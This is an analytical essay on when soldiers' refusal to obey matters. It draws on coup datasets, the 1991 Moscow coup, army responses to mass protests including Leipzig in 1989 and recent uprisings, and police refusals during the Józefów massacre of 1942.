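Coups from outside the political elite mostly fail, even though majors and colonels command the units that do the fighting. This is hard to explain if coups are decided like battles. Singh argues that generals have the contacts and influence to make a coup look finished before it has begun. De Bruin observes that plotters who coordinate well enough in advance can announce that they have taken power without moving any troops. Soldiers' habit of obeying generals may be just as important. Either way, most of the coups that enforcers stop are led by people with little authority over them. They stop about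 one in four of those led by their own top commanders.

Even the overall failure rate may be a poor measure of how loyal armies are. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues from a formal model that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. In this model, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept. It would stay near one half even if armies became much more loyal, because plotters would wait for better opportunities.

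This would explain why the rate has barely moved while coups have become rarer. Albrecht and colleagues' figures average more than eight attempts a year before 2000 and three a year from then until 2017. If Capozza is right, the best evidence of a reliable army is a long period without attempts, but an army with no wish to overthrow anybody would have the same record.

### Forces with a reason to resist

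Rulers have long tried to make resistance to coups more likely by building forces that answer directly to them, outside the army's chain of command. These include presidential guards, militarised police and militias. This practice, called counterbalancing, is a form of coup-proofing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who use it. Her dataset, described in *6+1 Questions* (2021), covers security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed.

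Rival forces might make a coup fail by fighting it, or by making it harder for plotters to organise, since commanders of separate forces rarely meet. De Bruin finds much more evidence in her cases that they fight, or that the plotters fear they will. A presidential guard that accepts a coup can expect the new rulers to demote or disband it, because it was created to stop coups.

Replacing the regiment in the earlier table with a presidential guard shows how much this matters. Suppose joining a successful coup is worth −1 to the guard, because the plotters will disband it anyway. The guard then does better by defending, both when the brigade joins (0 against −1) and when the brigade defends (3 against 0). It will therefore defend whatever it expects the brigade to do, and a brigade that understands this will defend too, since 2 is better than 0. The outcome in which both units join is no longer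 stable, and a broadcast cannot restore it unless it makes the brigade misjudge the guard.

The evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. Rulers secure enough to build a second armed force may be hard to overthrow for other reasons. The economist Jerg Gutmann, in a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), wanted to see whether the result on coup success holds with other measures of counterbalancing. De Bruin also finds that rival forces don't deter coup attempts, and that creating new ones can provoke them.

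Foreign troops can also stop a coup. In Benin in December 2025, an attempt failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened, according to ADF Magazine. Plotters can win over or intimidate their fellow officers, but they have less influence over foreign troops. The failure is therefore weak evidence of what Benin's own soldiers would have done without outside help.

In the model, a unit that resists on principle has the same effect as a guard that resists to save itself, because neither decision depends on *p*. A unit that is waiting to see who wins changes sides when *p* crosses its threshold. The way to tell principle from waiting is therefore to check what a unit did while the plotters still seemed likely to win, though even early resistance may have a selfish motive, as the guard's does.

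### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, although the plotters controlled the top of the chain of command. They included the vice-president, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea, took control of state television and, on the morning of 19 August, sent tanks into Moscow.

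The plotters had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin reached the republic's parliament building, climbed onto a tank and denounced the coup, and state television showed him doing it on the news that evening. Thousands of people gathered to protect the building. To complete the coup, the plotters needed troops who would attack through the crowd.

Singh argues, in Orbach's summary, that the plotters had far more power than Yeltsin's supporters and lost because of what they came to believe. Yeltsin's side spread the word that the coup's leaders were decrepit old men without support and that many soldiers were deserting them. Much of this was misinformation, and it exaggerated the soldiers' unwillingness to obey. But the plotters became almost certain that their troops would refuse orders, and this anticipated refusal led them to cancel the attack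 on the parliament at the last moment.

Some of the refusal during the August 1991 coup in Moscow was genuine. The best candidate for refusal on principle is Major Sergei Evdokimov, an officer in one of the armoured divisions sent into the city, who put a handful of tanks at Yeltsin's disposal on the first day, 19 August. The plotters held nearly everything at that point, so an officer who only wanted to be on the winning side is unlikely to have done this.

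General Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, seems to have been waiting to see which side would win. He brought paratroopers to Moscow on the defence minister's orders but stayed in touch with Yeltsin's camp, so he could claim to have helped whoever won. Yeltsin made him defence minister the following year.

The KGB's assault unit, Alpha, is harder to classify. It was to lead the attack, and its officers later said that they had refused. By then everyone in Moscow had an interest in claiming to have backed Yeltsin, but the officers also had good reasons to object at the time. In January 1991 Alpha had helped to storm the television tower in Vilnius, where civilians died, and the leadership in Moscow had avoided taking responsibility. After Vilnius, an officer might refuse because he didn't want to kill civilians, expected to take the blame, or thought the coup was failing. Many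 probably had all three reasons. Since the plotters called off the attack, nobody can know how many officers would have carried it out.

Principle mattered in Moscow, even though few men openly acted on it. Evdokimov's tanks could not have held off an army, but they lent some truth to the claim by Yeltsin's supporters that the army was coming over. The more people believed this, the safer it became to stall. Stalling was enough to stop the plotters because they needed the troops to attack. If they had arrested Yeltsin on the first morning, the same caution would have helped them.

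### Whom a failed coup protects

The Soviet soldiers who held back protected an elected leader, but soldiers who resist a coup quite often protect a dictator. The German officers who stayed loyal in July 1944 kept Hitler in power for another nine months, and a list of failed coups would count their loyalty in the same way as Evdokimov's defiance.

Plotters who overthrow a dictator don't usually bring democracy. Albrecht and colleagues studied dictatorships since 1950 and found that a coup by combat officers, whether or not it succeeded, made a democratic transition about 105 percent more likely in that year and the next two. They found no significant effect for coups by elite officers. If they are right, the coups that soldiers most often defeat, those by combat officers, are also the ones more likely to lead to democracy.

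However, their own estimates don't firmly establish that difference. The estimated effect for elite coups was also positive but less precise, and the gap between the two is well within the margin of error. Both kinds of coup made a change from one dictatorship to another far more likely, about sevenfold for combat officers and more than tenfold for elite officers. On average, then, soldiers who help to stop a coup against a dictator may mostly be preventing another dictator from taking over.

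An elected government that survives a coup can also become more repressive. After the 2016 coup in Turkey failed, Erdoğan purged the army and the public service, arrested political opponents and shut down media organisations. De Bruin notes that rulers who survive a coup frequently use it to justify repression. Turkey's main opposition parties were right to oppose the coup, but its failure still left Erdoğan with fewer checks on his power.

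Failed coups are good evidence that a small group of officers can't count on the rest of the armed forces, but poor evidence that the rest would object to tyranny. Before counting a failed coup as protection against tyranny, we would want to know that the plotters were attacking a lawful government and that at least some units resisted even though they expected to lose. The failed 1991 coup in Moscow probably qualifies because of men like Evdokimov, but we have no such evidence for most of the roughly 250 coups that have failed since 1950.

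The most recent entry on Powell and Thyne's list illustrates the problem. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes how soldiers in Niger attacked key sites in the capital on 29 August 2026, in an apparent attempt to overthrow the junta of General Abdourahamane Tchiani, which had ruled since 2023. State television went off the air for about an hour. The coup failed, and a diplomatic source quoted in Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026) said that the presidential guard had retaken the air base with Russian help. The same guard, then commanded by Tchiani, had detained Niger's elected president three years earlier.

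## Mass protests and whether the army's refusal brings rulers down

Rulers usually fall when their armies refuse to attack a mass protest, but they also often fall when their armies do attack. Refusal therefore affects a ruler's survival less than the famous cases suggest. It may have more effect on what replaces him, since democracy has followed refusals far more often than it has followed crackdowns.

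### How an uprising reaches the army

Most protests end without involving the army. Police with batons and tear gas can break up a march of a few thousand people, and the ruler can arrest the organisers, promise reforms or wait for everyone to go home. The endgame begins when these measures fail and the police can no longer contain a growing crowd that wants the ruler gone. In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) call troops the dictator's last line of defence at this point. He probably can't stay in power without the troops, though their support may not be enough.

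The generals now have a great deal of leverage and can ask for money or political concessions in return for defending the ruler. But a ruler who may soon be in exile can't promise them much. According to GIGA's *The Dictator's Endgame*, which summarises the same researchers' case studies of Burma, Sudan and East Germany, dictators fell when they could not credibly both reward generals for loyalty and threaten punishment for desertion.

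Commanders can attack the crowd, keep their troops in barracks, openly side with the protesters or take power themselves. The South Korean army stayed in barracks in 1960, as did Czechoslovakia's in 1989. Tunisian soldiers went further in 2011, climbing out of their armoured vehicles and posing for pictures with demonstrators. Croissant and colleagues count all three as loyalty shifts, because in each case the ruler could no longer use his army and the army had not taken power itself.

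Ordinary soldiers can't decide whether an army deploys, but they can fire over people's heads, fail to turn up or desert. These acts rarely stop a crackdown by themselves. In Syria in 2011, crack units obeyed President Bashar al-Assad's orders to attack protesters, and large numbers of soldiers deserted afterwards. Reluctance in the ranks has more effect when it worries the generals before a crackdown.

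### Forty endgames

To find out how armies respond, Croissant and colleagues extended an existing dataset of resistance campaigns to 2014, which gave them 79 mostly nonviolent campaigns that aimed to change a regime or at least its leader. They kept only those that met at least medium-scale repression, because they assumed that a ruler turns to the army only after the police have failed. They also required that the country was a dictatorship, that at least 1,000 people took part and that the protests posed a real threat to the regime. Forty endgames between 1946 and 2014 remained.

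For each endgame they recorded the army's initial response and what happened to the leader and the regime. Adding up their cases gives these totals:

| Army's initial response | Endgames | Leader left within one year | Democratic transition within three years | Democracy after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Military coup | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 of 5 known |

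The authors mention fourteen loyalty shifts at one point but list fifteen. They may have been counting countries, since South Korea appears twice.

The two leaders who stayed in power for more than a year after a loyalty shift did not stay much longer. Ramiz Alia of Albania resigned after the opposition won the election of March 1992, and Didier Ratsiraka of Madagascar lost a presidential runoff in February 1993. Some of the seven rulers who survived by using the army stayed for a long time. Chun Doo-hwan governed South Korea until 1988, and Assad held on in Syria until rebels took Damascus in December 2024.

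### How much the refusals achieved

Leaders lost office within a year in 87 percent of the cases where the army shifted its loyalty and 63 percent of those where it repressed the protests. With so few cases, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the army's choice made no difference. Democratic transitions occurred in 80 percent of loyalty shifts and 26 percent of repressions, a gap that would arise by chance only about one time in 400.

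If the fifteen armies that refused had attacked instead, and their rulers had then fared like the other nineteen, nine or ten of the fifteen rulers would still have fallen within a year. Thirteen actually fell, so by this estimate refusal accounts for only three or four departures. But it accounts for about eight of the twelve democratic transitions that followed, since about four would have happened anyway.

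Even these estimates may give refusal too much credit, because armies don't choose at random which rulers to desert. Suppose that weak rulers have a 90 percent chance of falling and the rest have a 60 percent chance, whatever the army does. If generals can tell them apart and desert only the weak ones, rulers will fall at rates much like the real ones even though refusal has no effect. Argentina in 1982 may be such a case. The army there gave up power after losing the Falklands War, but the defeat had probably already ended the junta leader's hold on power.

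Something similar could explain the gap in democratic transitions. Eleven of the fifteen loyalty shifts happened between 1982 and 1998, when democracy was spreading quickly and the Soviet Union was abandoning its allies. An army in those years might have refused because it expected democracy to come anyway. But the communist collapse can't be the whole explanation. In the eleven cases outside Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Romania and Albania, ten leaders left within a year and ten countries became democracies within three years.

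The comparison may also understate what refusal does. Croissant and colleagues classify armies by their first response, but some armies attacked the crowd and then turned on the ruler. In Greece, officers overthrew the dictator Georgios Papadopoulos in November 1973, about a week after the army had crushed a student uprising for him. In Venezuela in 1958, mutinies and defections followed a crackdown and drove President Marcos Pérez Jiménez into exile. Mali's army shot protesters in March 1991 and arrested the president within days. Croissant and colleagues count all three rulers as having fallen despite repression, although they fell partly because soldiers stopped defending them.

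Other rulers fell even though soldiers carried out a crackdown, because someone else withdrew support. Polish troops and police put down protests by shipyard workers in 1970, but party leaders came to see Władysław Gomułka as a liability and removed him. In Thailand, the king stepped in after soldiers fired on crowds in 1973 and again in 1992.

A ruler who expects both his police and his army to disobey may give way before ordering any serious repression. Croissant and colleagues exclude such campaigns, so their cases leave out anticipated refusal, even though it would have been as effective there as refusal can be.

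All six coups removed the leader, but only two led to a democratic transition within three years. Egypt's generals forced President Hosni Mubarak out in 2011, and two years later General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi overthrew his elected successor. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* similarly reports that the less the military did to topple the old regime, the more democratic the new one tends to be. Even after a loyalty shift, the army can keep a good deal of power. Officers kept significant privileges or a veto over policy in about half the countries where Croissant and colleagues record such a shift.

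### A rare way for a dictator to fall

Croissant and colleagues cite data showing that nonviolent mass protest brought down only 7 percent of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, while coups by soldiers or other insiders brought down about a third. Most dictators, then, never have to find out whether the army will fire on a huge crowd in the capital.

The 7 percent is probably too low, because some leaders disguise their reason for leaving, and their resignations can look like ordinary changes of leader. Erich Honecker of East Germany cited poor health in October 1989, after party colleagues alarmed by the protests had pressed him to go. Slobodan Milošević of Serbia cited a decision by the election commission in 2000.

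Popular revolts have also become a more common way for autocrats to lose power. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) uses a broader category that includes strikes and riots. It finds that such revolts accounted for 4 percent of autocrats' exits during the Cold War, 12 percent afterwards, and a quarter between 2010 and 2012. Coups fell from about half of all exits in the 1960s and 1970s to less than 10 percent in the last decade studied. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, also by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, attributes the shift partly to the decline of military regimes, where leaders normally changed through coups, and partly to communication technology that makes large protests easier to organise.

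More revolts do not necessarily lead to more refusals. In Croissant and colleagues' data, only three of the twelve endgames since 2000 led to a loyalty shift, while six led to repression and three to a coup.

### Forty-six times more likely?

The best-known estimate of what defections achieve comes from Stephan and Chenoweth (2008). In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, they compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They recorded a defection only when the security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, they reported that defections made success 46 times more likely. They found no significant effect among violent ones.

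The figure of 46.5 multiplies the odds of success against failure rather than the probability of success. Suppose campaigns without defections succeed once for every two times they fail, a success rate of 33 percent. Multiplying those odds by 46.5 gives about 23 successes for each failure, or 96 percent, which makes success roughly three times as likely. That is still a large effect, but with only 94 campaigns the true figure could be very different.

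Timing is a bigger problem, because Stephan and Chenoweth counted any large defection up to the end of a campaign, whether the police stopped obeying in the first week or on the last afternoon. They acknowledge that they therefore can't establish causation. They also worry that their list over-represents successful campaigns, since those that governments crushed at the start often left too little evidence to be included.

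Stephan and Chenoweth also found that security forces defected in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without a large-scale defection. They suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may have shifted their loyalty instead. This fits Sharp's view that rulers depend on a whole population and not only on the people with guns.

Stephan and Chenoweth had also expected nonviolent campaigns to cause more defections than violent ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) offers a good explanation, that earlier researchers had lumped together very different kinds of disloyalty. When Dahl and colleagues separated them, they found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers and police more likely to shirk, to publicly criticise the regime or back the opposition, and to withdraw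 their support. Desertion and switching sides are more likely during violent campaigns.

The difference makes sense because a soldier facing unarmed people can stand still and probably come to no harm. If they are shooting at him, standing still may get him killed, so he either fights or leaves. A measure that combines shirking with desertion can therefore show little effect of nonviolence, because shirking becomes more common while desertion becomes less common.

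An army can greatly help a peaceful movement without joining it. In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) find that widespread defection, including when soldiers merely stand idle, greatly improves a nonviolent campaign's chances of success and tends to end the campaign quickly. They add that brutal repression can also end a campaign quickly.

### Which armies refuse

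Armies that have already committed abuses for a ruler are more likely to attack protesters for him. In the cases Croissant and colleagues collected, 14 of the 25 armies with such a record chose repression, compared with 5 of the 15 without one. Officers who have tortured or killed for a regime have reason to fear its successor. The East European armies' clean record may help explain why they let their governments fall. But China's army also had a comparatively clean record when it attacked the protesters around Tiananmen Square.

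Armies are also more likely to repress protests when rulers fill the officer corps with people from their own ethnic group, sect or region. Eleven of the 17 armies recruited this way chose repression, compared with 8 of the other 23. Armies were even more likely to use force when they were defending their own military government, and did so in 9 of 12 such endgames.

The data offer little support for the idea, common among researchers, that soldiers find it harder to attack a crowd drawn from all parts of society. Protesters were diverse in 15 of the 19 repressions and in 19 of the 21 cases where the army shifted its loyalty or staged a coup. But the measure is crude, because it counts classes and religions, while what matters to a soldier is presumably whether the crowd resembles his own family. Croissant and colleagues also apply it inconsistently. They classify the South Korean movement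 of 1980 as diverse, yet they use that year's uprising in Gwangju as an example of a narrow, regional protest that troops from elsewhere were willing to crush.

An army that turns against a ruler sometimes takes power itself. The political scientist Kara Kingma Neu (2021) argues that whether it does depends on how the ruler had treated it. If he came to power with the army's help and then built a civilian party to replace it, the army has both a grievance and the means to seize power, as in Mali in 1991. If he had put loyalists in charge of rival security forces, the army is likely to be resentful but too divided for a coup, so it tends to support the opposition, as Benin's did in 1990. Neu finds support for this in campaigns against authoritarian governments between 1950 and 2011.

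Dworschak (2020) argues in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* that the effect of dividing the security forces on their loyalty depends on why the government divided them. Forces set up to watch one another tend to be resentful and badly coordinated. Forces set up for different jobs, such as fighting wars and controlling riots, should do those jobs better and be less likely to think they are losing. This should also make them less likely to defect, since soldiers don't want to be on the losing side.

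To test this, Dworschak studied 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1981 and 2006. He measures specialisation with an index:

*D* = 2√*j* + Σ*s*²

Here *j* is the number of separate ground forces and *s* is each force's share of the total personnel. A country with one force scores 3, while a country with five forces scores about 5 if one of them has 70 percent of the personnel and the other four split the rest equally. The index gives higher scores to unequal forces because a small unit beside a large army is more likely to have a specialist role than to counterbalance the army.

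Dworschak estimates that moving from 3 to 5 cuts the probability of a defection in a given year from 76 to 14 percent in an otherwise average country with a very low risk of coups. This is close to the most favourable case. At a typical level of coup risk, his coefficients imply a fall from about 40 to 16 percent. Where the risk is very high, the effect probably reverses. He counts only forces that openly switched sides, so his results may not apply to soldiers who simply do nothing, which is what most loyalty shifts require.

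Tunisia fits the argument well. Under President Habib Bourguiba, a well-funded army helped put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984. Its officers disliked the work, but there are no accounts of insubordination. His successor, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and poor, and it did not keep him in power in 2011. The army's poverty may have mattered because the soldiers could not control the crowds, as Dworschak stresses, or because they owed Ben Ali nothing.

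### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

East Germany's rulers lost control of the streets in Leipzig in a single evening, about a month before the Berlin Wall opened. Opponents of the government had been marching through the city on Mondays after peace prayers in its churches. On 2 October up to 20,000 people marched. They broke through one police line, then met another equipped with helmets, shields, batons and dogs. According to *October 2, 1989*, published by Runde Ecke Leipzig, the museum in the city's former secret police headquarters, the police used more brutal force that evening than ever before in Leipzig.

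The authorities meant to prevent the next march. The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* describes the plan that the district police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, drew up and the interior minister approved. It called for about 8,000 men, including police, secret police, factory militias and some army companies. It also called for 5,000 party members and officials to argue with the crowd. If a march formed anyway, the forces would split it up, surround each group and arrest the ringleaders. On 8 October Honecker told the party's regional leaders that any further riots were "to be prevented from the outset".

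Officials also tried to frighten people into staying at home. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, a militia commander's letter in the local newspaper left no doubt that the forces were ready to use violence. The killings around Tiananmen Square had taken place only four months earlier.

On the afternoon of 9 October the conductor Kurt Masur called three senior party officials, a churchman and a writer to his home. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Masur warned the officials of civil war if armed police fired into the crowd. By half past four the group had agreed on an appeal for calm and dialogue, which went out on local radio and in the churches. Civil rights activists had meanwhile produced 30,000 leaflets asking demonstrators and security forces to avoid violence.

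The police had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 came. As the prayers ended, tens of thousands appeared from all directions within about 15 minutes. Interior ministry officials in Berlin watched on a live television link without sound. They had rehearsed the operation the day before, including which way they would push the crowd, and now saw that they could not carry it out. At 18:35 Straßenburg obtained the interior minister's permission to limit his men to protecting themselves.

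Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in Leipzig, telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the main railway station as planned. Hackenberg then ordered the forces to take no action unless demonstrators attacked people or buildings. By the time Krenz called back, the march had passed the station.

Accounts differ on who made the decision. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* says Honecker could not be reached, and the acting party secretary revoked the order on his own authority after the police chief suggested a retreat. In Hertle's account, the interior minister played a larger part. Krenz's supporters later claimed some of the credit for him, but his call came after the march had passed the station, too late to have saved it. In any case, the men in Leipzig had to act before their leaders in Berlin had agreed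 on what to do.

Some of the enforcers had already refused. Only one militia battalion arrived at full strength, while five companies turned up with 40 to 58 percent of their members. The rest had stayed at home or joined the other side. The militiamen worked in local factories and would have been facing their colleagues. The absences must have made a crackdown look less promising, but Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd is what made the authorities give up on stopping the march.

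Leipzig is therefore a less clear example of refusal than it seems. Croissant and colleagues count East Germany as a loyalty shift by an army that stayed in barracks. But on 9 October the government kept most of the army in the background, and Hertle describes no order to fire that soldiers disobeyed. Straßenburg asked to abandon a plan that he could no longer carry out without a massacre, and it is unknown whether he could have carried it out even by massacring protesters. DW suggests that the forces were overwhelmed by the size of the crowd and had prepared for a violent crowd, not a peaceful one.

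East Germany's rulers could not rely on a foreign army in 1989. Soviet troops had helped crush the East German uprising of 1953, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not intend to use them this time. Dworschak cites this as a reason for East German forces to expect their side to lose.

West German television spread the news of the peaceful march across East Germany. On 10 October a police report on morale in Leipzig recorded the view that police methods could no longer deal with what was happening. Hertle took his title from this view. Honecker resigned on 18 October. The militia's absence and Straßenburg's retreat probably contributed more to his resignation than any refusal by the army, because they showed everyone that the police could not stop a march.

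### Four recent uprisings

Recent uprisings suggest that the army's choice still matters a great deal when the police have failed. By 2019, Algeria's army had sided with protesters, Sudan's had removed the president, and Venezuela's was helping to suppress protests (GIGA 2019). The four uprisings below are prominent cases, not a random sample, but they show how quickly an army can change its response.

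In Bangladesh, student protests against job quotas grew into a revolt against Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in July 2024. The police and other security forces killed hundreds of people, and Hasina sent the army out to enforce a curfew. Some soldiers had already fired when the army's chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, a relative of Hasina by marriage, decided that the army would not shoot civilians to save her government. On 5 August huge crowds marched on the capital and Hasina fled to India. The army's loyalty had shifted by early August, though an observer in July might have classified the case as repression.

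Nepal's government fell a day after police killed 19 people on 8 September 2025 during protests against corruption and a ban on social media. On 9 September crowds set fire to the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. Soldiers took control of the streets that night, and their commander helped to arrange the talks that led to a civilian interim government. The army had largely stood aside until then, which helped to remove Oli, but troops probably couldn't have kept him in office for long. Nepal was a democracy, so its crisis would not qualify as an endgame in Croissant and colleagues' data.

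In Madagascar, a refusal turned into a coup within days. Protests over power and water cuts began in September 2025, and on 11 October an army unit called CAPSAT urged soldiers to disobey orders to shoot and joined the demonstrators. The same unit had helped to bring President Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009. The protesters wanted Rajoelina gone, and he fled the country, but they did not choose his replacement. On 14 October Colonel Michael Randrianirina, a CAPSAT officer, announced that the military was taking over.

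Iran's security forces stayed loyal during the protests over the collapse of the currency, which started in Tehran on 28 December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 and 9 January the forces shot demonstrators in many cities, killing thousands, while the authorities cut off the internet. No major unit changed sides, and by the end of January the protests had largely subsided with the leadership still in place.

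Iran's government relied mainly on the police, the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a militia under the Guards' command. The Guards exist to protect the Islamic Republic, and many men in these forces had taken part in earlier crackdowns, so they had much to lose from a change of regime. The forces were also specialised enough that the government did not have to depend on the regular army, which had many conscripts, and nobody learned whether those conscripts would have fired.

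## Campaigns of mass killing and the men who declined to take part

Soldiers and police have refused to kill civilians even during the worst campaigns of mass murder, but their refusals have rarely saved many victims, because the organisers could usually find other men willing to kill. Evidence that some men refused therefore does not by itself show that fewer civilians died.

### Józefów, July 1942

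The best evidence on individual refusal comes from a German police unit whose commander made it easy for his men to decline to take part in a massacre. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged conscripts from Hamburg, where the Nazis had been weaker than in most German cities. Many had been dock workers or lorry drivers. In July 1942, 1,800 Jews lived in Józefów, a village in the Lublin district of occupied Poland. That month the battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, received orders to send the young men among them to a labour camp and shoot the rest, about 1,500 women, children and old people.

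In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning reconstructs what happened from the interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion. Trapp wept as he explained the order at dawn, then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to hold his tongue, and another ten or twelve men followed.

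Fewer than 3 percent of the battalion accepted Trapp's offer when he made it. More dropped out once the killing began. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty or stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. Others shot one or more people and then asked to stop, or fired past their victims until an officer excused them. Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992), his book about the battalion, that perhaps 10 percent, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers.

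The true share may be even lower, because the former policemen were talking to prosecutors and had good reason to say they hadn't fired. Many also said they hadn't heard Trapp's offer. Admitting that they had would have undermined the defence that they had no choice.

If 10 to 20 percent of its 500 men stepped out, the battalion still had 400 to 450, which was enough to carry out the massacre. The first company shot its victims in two squads of about 35 men, and each squad took a truckload of roughly 35 people at a time. These two squads could have killed all of the some 1,500 victims in about 21 truckloads each. This was too slow for the officers, who wanted to finish by nightfall, so they also sent the second company into the forest and brought in the third to guard the market place, and the killing was complete by dusk.

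Most of the men who avoided shooting still helped in other ways. The day before the shooting, one lieutenant told Trapp's adjutant that he could not take part in shooting women and children, and got the job of escorting the labourers to Lublin. The first company's sergeant excused some men, who then guarded the road from the village to the forest. Somebody had to do these jobs, so a reluctant man who did one freed another man to shoot.

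Refusal can slow the killing. If a fraction *r* of the shooters refuse, nobody replaces them, and the rest work at the same pace, the killing takes 1/(1 − *r*) times as long. With 20 percent refusing, a massacre that would have lasted 16 hours lasts 20, and a campaign of eleven months lasts nearly fourteen. The delay helps the victims only if something happens in that time that lets them escape or makes the killers stop. That was unlikely at Józefów, where the officers had replacements waiting in the market place and no enemy army was nearby.

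### How the organisers kept the killing going

After Józefów, the battalion's men had to do less of the killing themselves. They mostly cleared ghettos and put the inhabitants on trains to the killing centre at Treblinka, where other people murdered them out of the policemen's sight. A company usually worked alongside auxiliaries from Trawniki, an SS camp that trained Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians recruited from among prisoners of war. The auxiliaries did most of the beating and shooting inside the ghettos while the policemen guarded the perimeter. Years later the policemen still spoke of Józefów with horror, but of the deportations with detachment. Browning reports that their standard refrain was "I was only in the police cordon there".

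Specialists also took over many of the shootings. At Łomazy in August 1942, the auxiliaries shot people until they were too drunk to continue, and the policemen then shot the remaining victims. At the Majdanek and Poniatowa camps in November 1943, the Security Police supplied the shooters. When an operation needed only a few men, officers asked for volunteers or picked men they knew were willing.

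Battalion 101 helped to shoot at least 38,000 Jews and to deport about 45,000 to Treblinka. Roughly 30,500 of the shooting victims died at Majdanek and Poniatowa. Others did the killing at those two camps and at Treblinka, which together account for about nine-tenths of the 83,000 deaths, so a policeman unwilling to shoot anyone could still have contributed to most of them.

Browning compares this division of labour with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which a scientist told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. When the volunteers could hear the stranger's protests, two-thirds continued to the most extreme shocks. The share fell to 40 percent when they could also see him, and to 30 percent when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. But nearly all obeyed when they only did a supporting task and someone else gave the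 shocks. This pattern fits the policemen's behaviour well, though the percentages don't apply to real massacres, because Milgram's volunteers knew that they were causing no permanent injury.

Another of Milgram's results suggests why leniency may have suited the organisers. When actors posing as other members of the group openly refused to continue, 90 percent of the volunteers stopped too. Letting a few reluctant policemen move quietly to guard duty may have prevented an open, collective refusal that could have spread to the rest.

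The refusals at Józefów should not be credited with the switch to deportation. The killing centres and the Trawniki units already existed, and the battalion shot the Jews of Józefów only because the railway line to the Sobibór killing centre was out of action. The link between the shooters' distress and the change in killing method is clearer among the SS leadership. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, watched a mass shooting near Minsk in August 1941, and his officers soon began testing gas, partly to spare the shooters. Their distress changed the campaign by giving the organisers a reason to find a method that needed fewer shooters.

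The killing also did not use up soldiers whom Germany needed at the front. Browning finds that Odilo Globocnik, the SS chief in the Lublin district, was told to clear the ghettos but was not given the men to do it. He improvised with auxiliaries and with police battalions whose conscripts the army considered too old for front-line service. The share of the Holocaust's eventual victims who had been killed rose from 20 to 25 percent in mid-March 1942 to 75 to 80 percent eleven months later.

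### Browning, Goldhagen and the willingness to kill

Historians disagree about why so few men stepped out. Browning thinks conformity, deference to authority and ambition mattered most, in a war that had already led Germans to feel they owed Jews nothing. One man told his interrogators that he hadn't wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Two who did refuse said they had businesses or trades to return to and didn't need a career in the police.

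Daniel Goldhagen rejects this kind of explanation in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argues that beliefs about Jews widespread in Germany for decades led ordinary Germans to kill, and would have led millions more to kill in the same position. He opens with Captain Wolfgang Hoffmann, the officer who had berated the first man to step out at Józefów. Hoffmann later refused, in writing, to sign a declaration that he would not steal or plunder, because he found it insulting to a decent German soldier. Goldhagen takes this as evidence that officers could defy orders they thought wrong, and that Hoffmann did not think it wrong to kill Jews.

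Browning describes a less confident Hoffmann, who had stomach cramps, probably caused in part by the killings, and hid them from his superiors to keep his command. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a man can believe in a murderous policy and still be ill when he carries it out.

The dispute matters a great deal for judging the killers, but much less for estimating how many lives refusal saved. If Browning is right, the organisers could turn an unpromising group of reservists into killers within a day. If Goldhagen is right, most of the reservists were willing from the start, and Germany had millions more like them. In either case, the organisers could do without 50 to 100 shooters.

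The disagreement matters more for other campaigns. Goldhagen's account suggests that a government would struggle to find killers if its people did not already despise the victims, whereas Browning's suggests that ordinary men in many countries might kill. Goldhagen also thinks people overrate the importance of gas chambers. He has a point, since the Germans and their helpers shot at least 1.5 million Jews, and those shootings alone would rank among the largest massacres in history.

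### What happened to Germans who refused

Defendants in postwar trials often said they would have been executed for refusing. But according to Browning, no defendant or lawyer in hundreds of trials over more than four decades documented a single case of a man being executed for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Although any men who were executed could not testify, defence lawyers had a strong reason to look for records of their cases.

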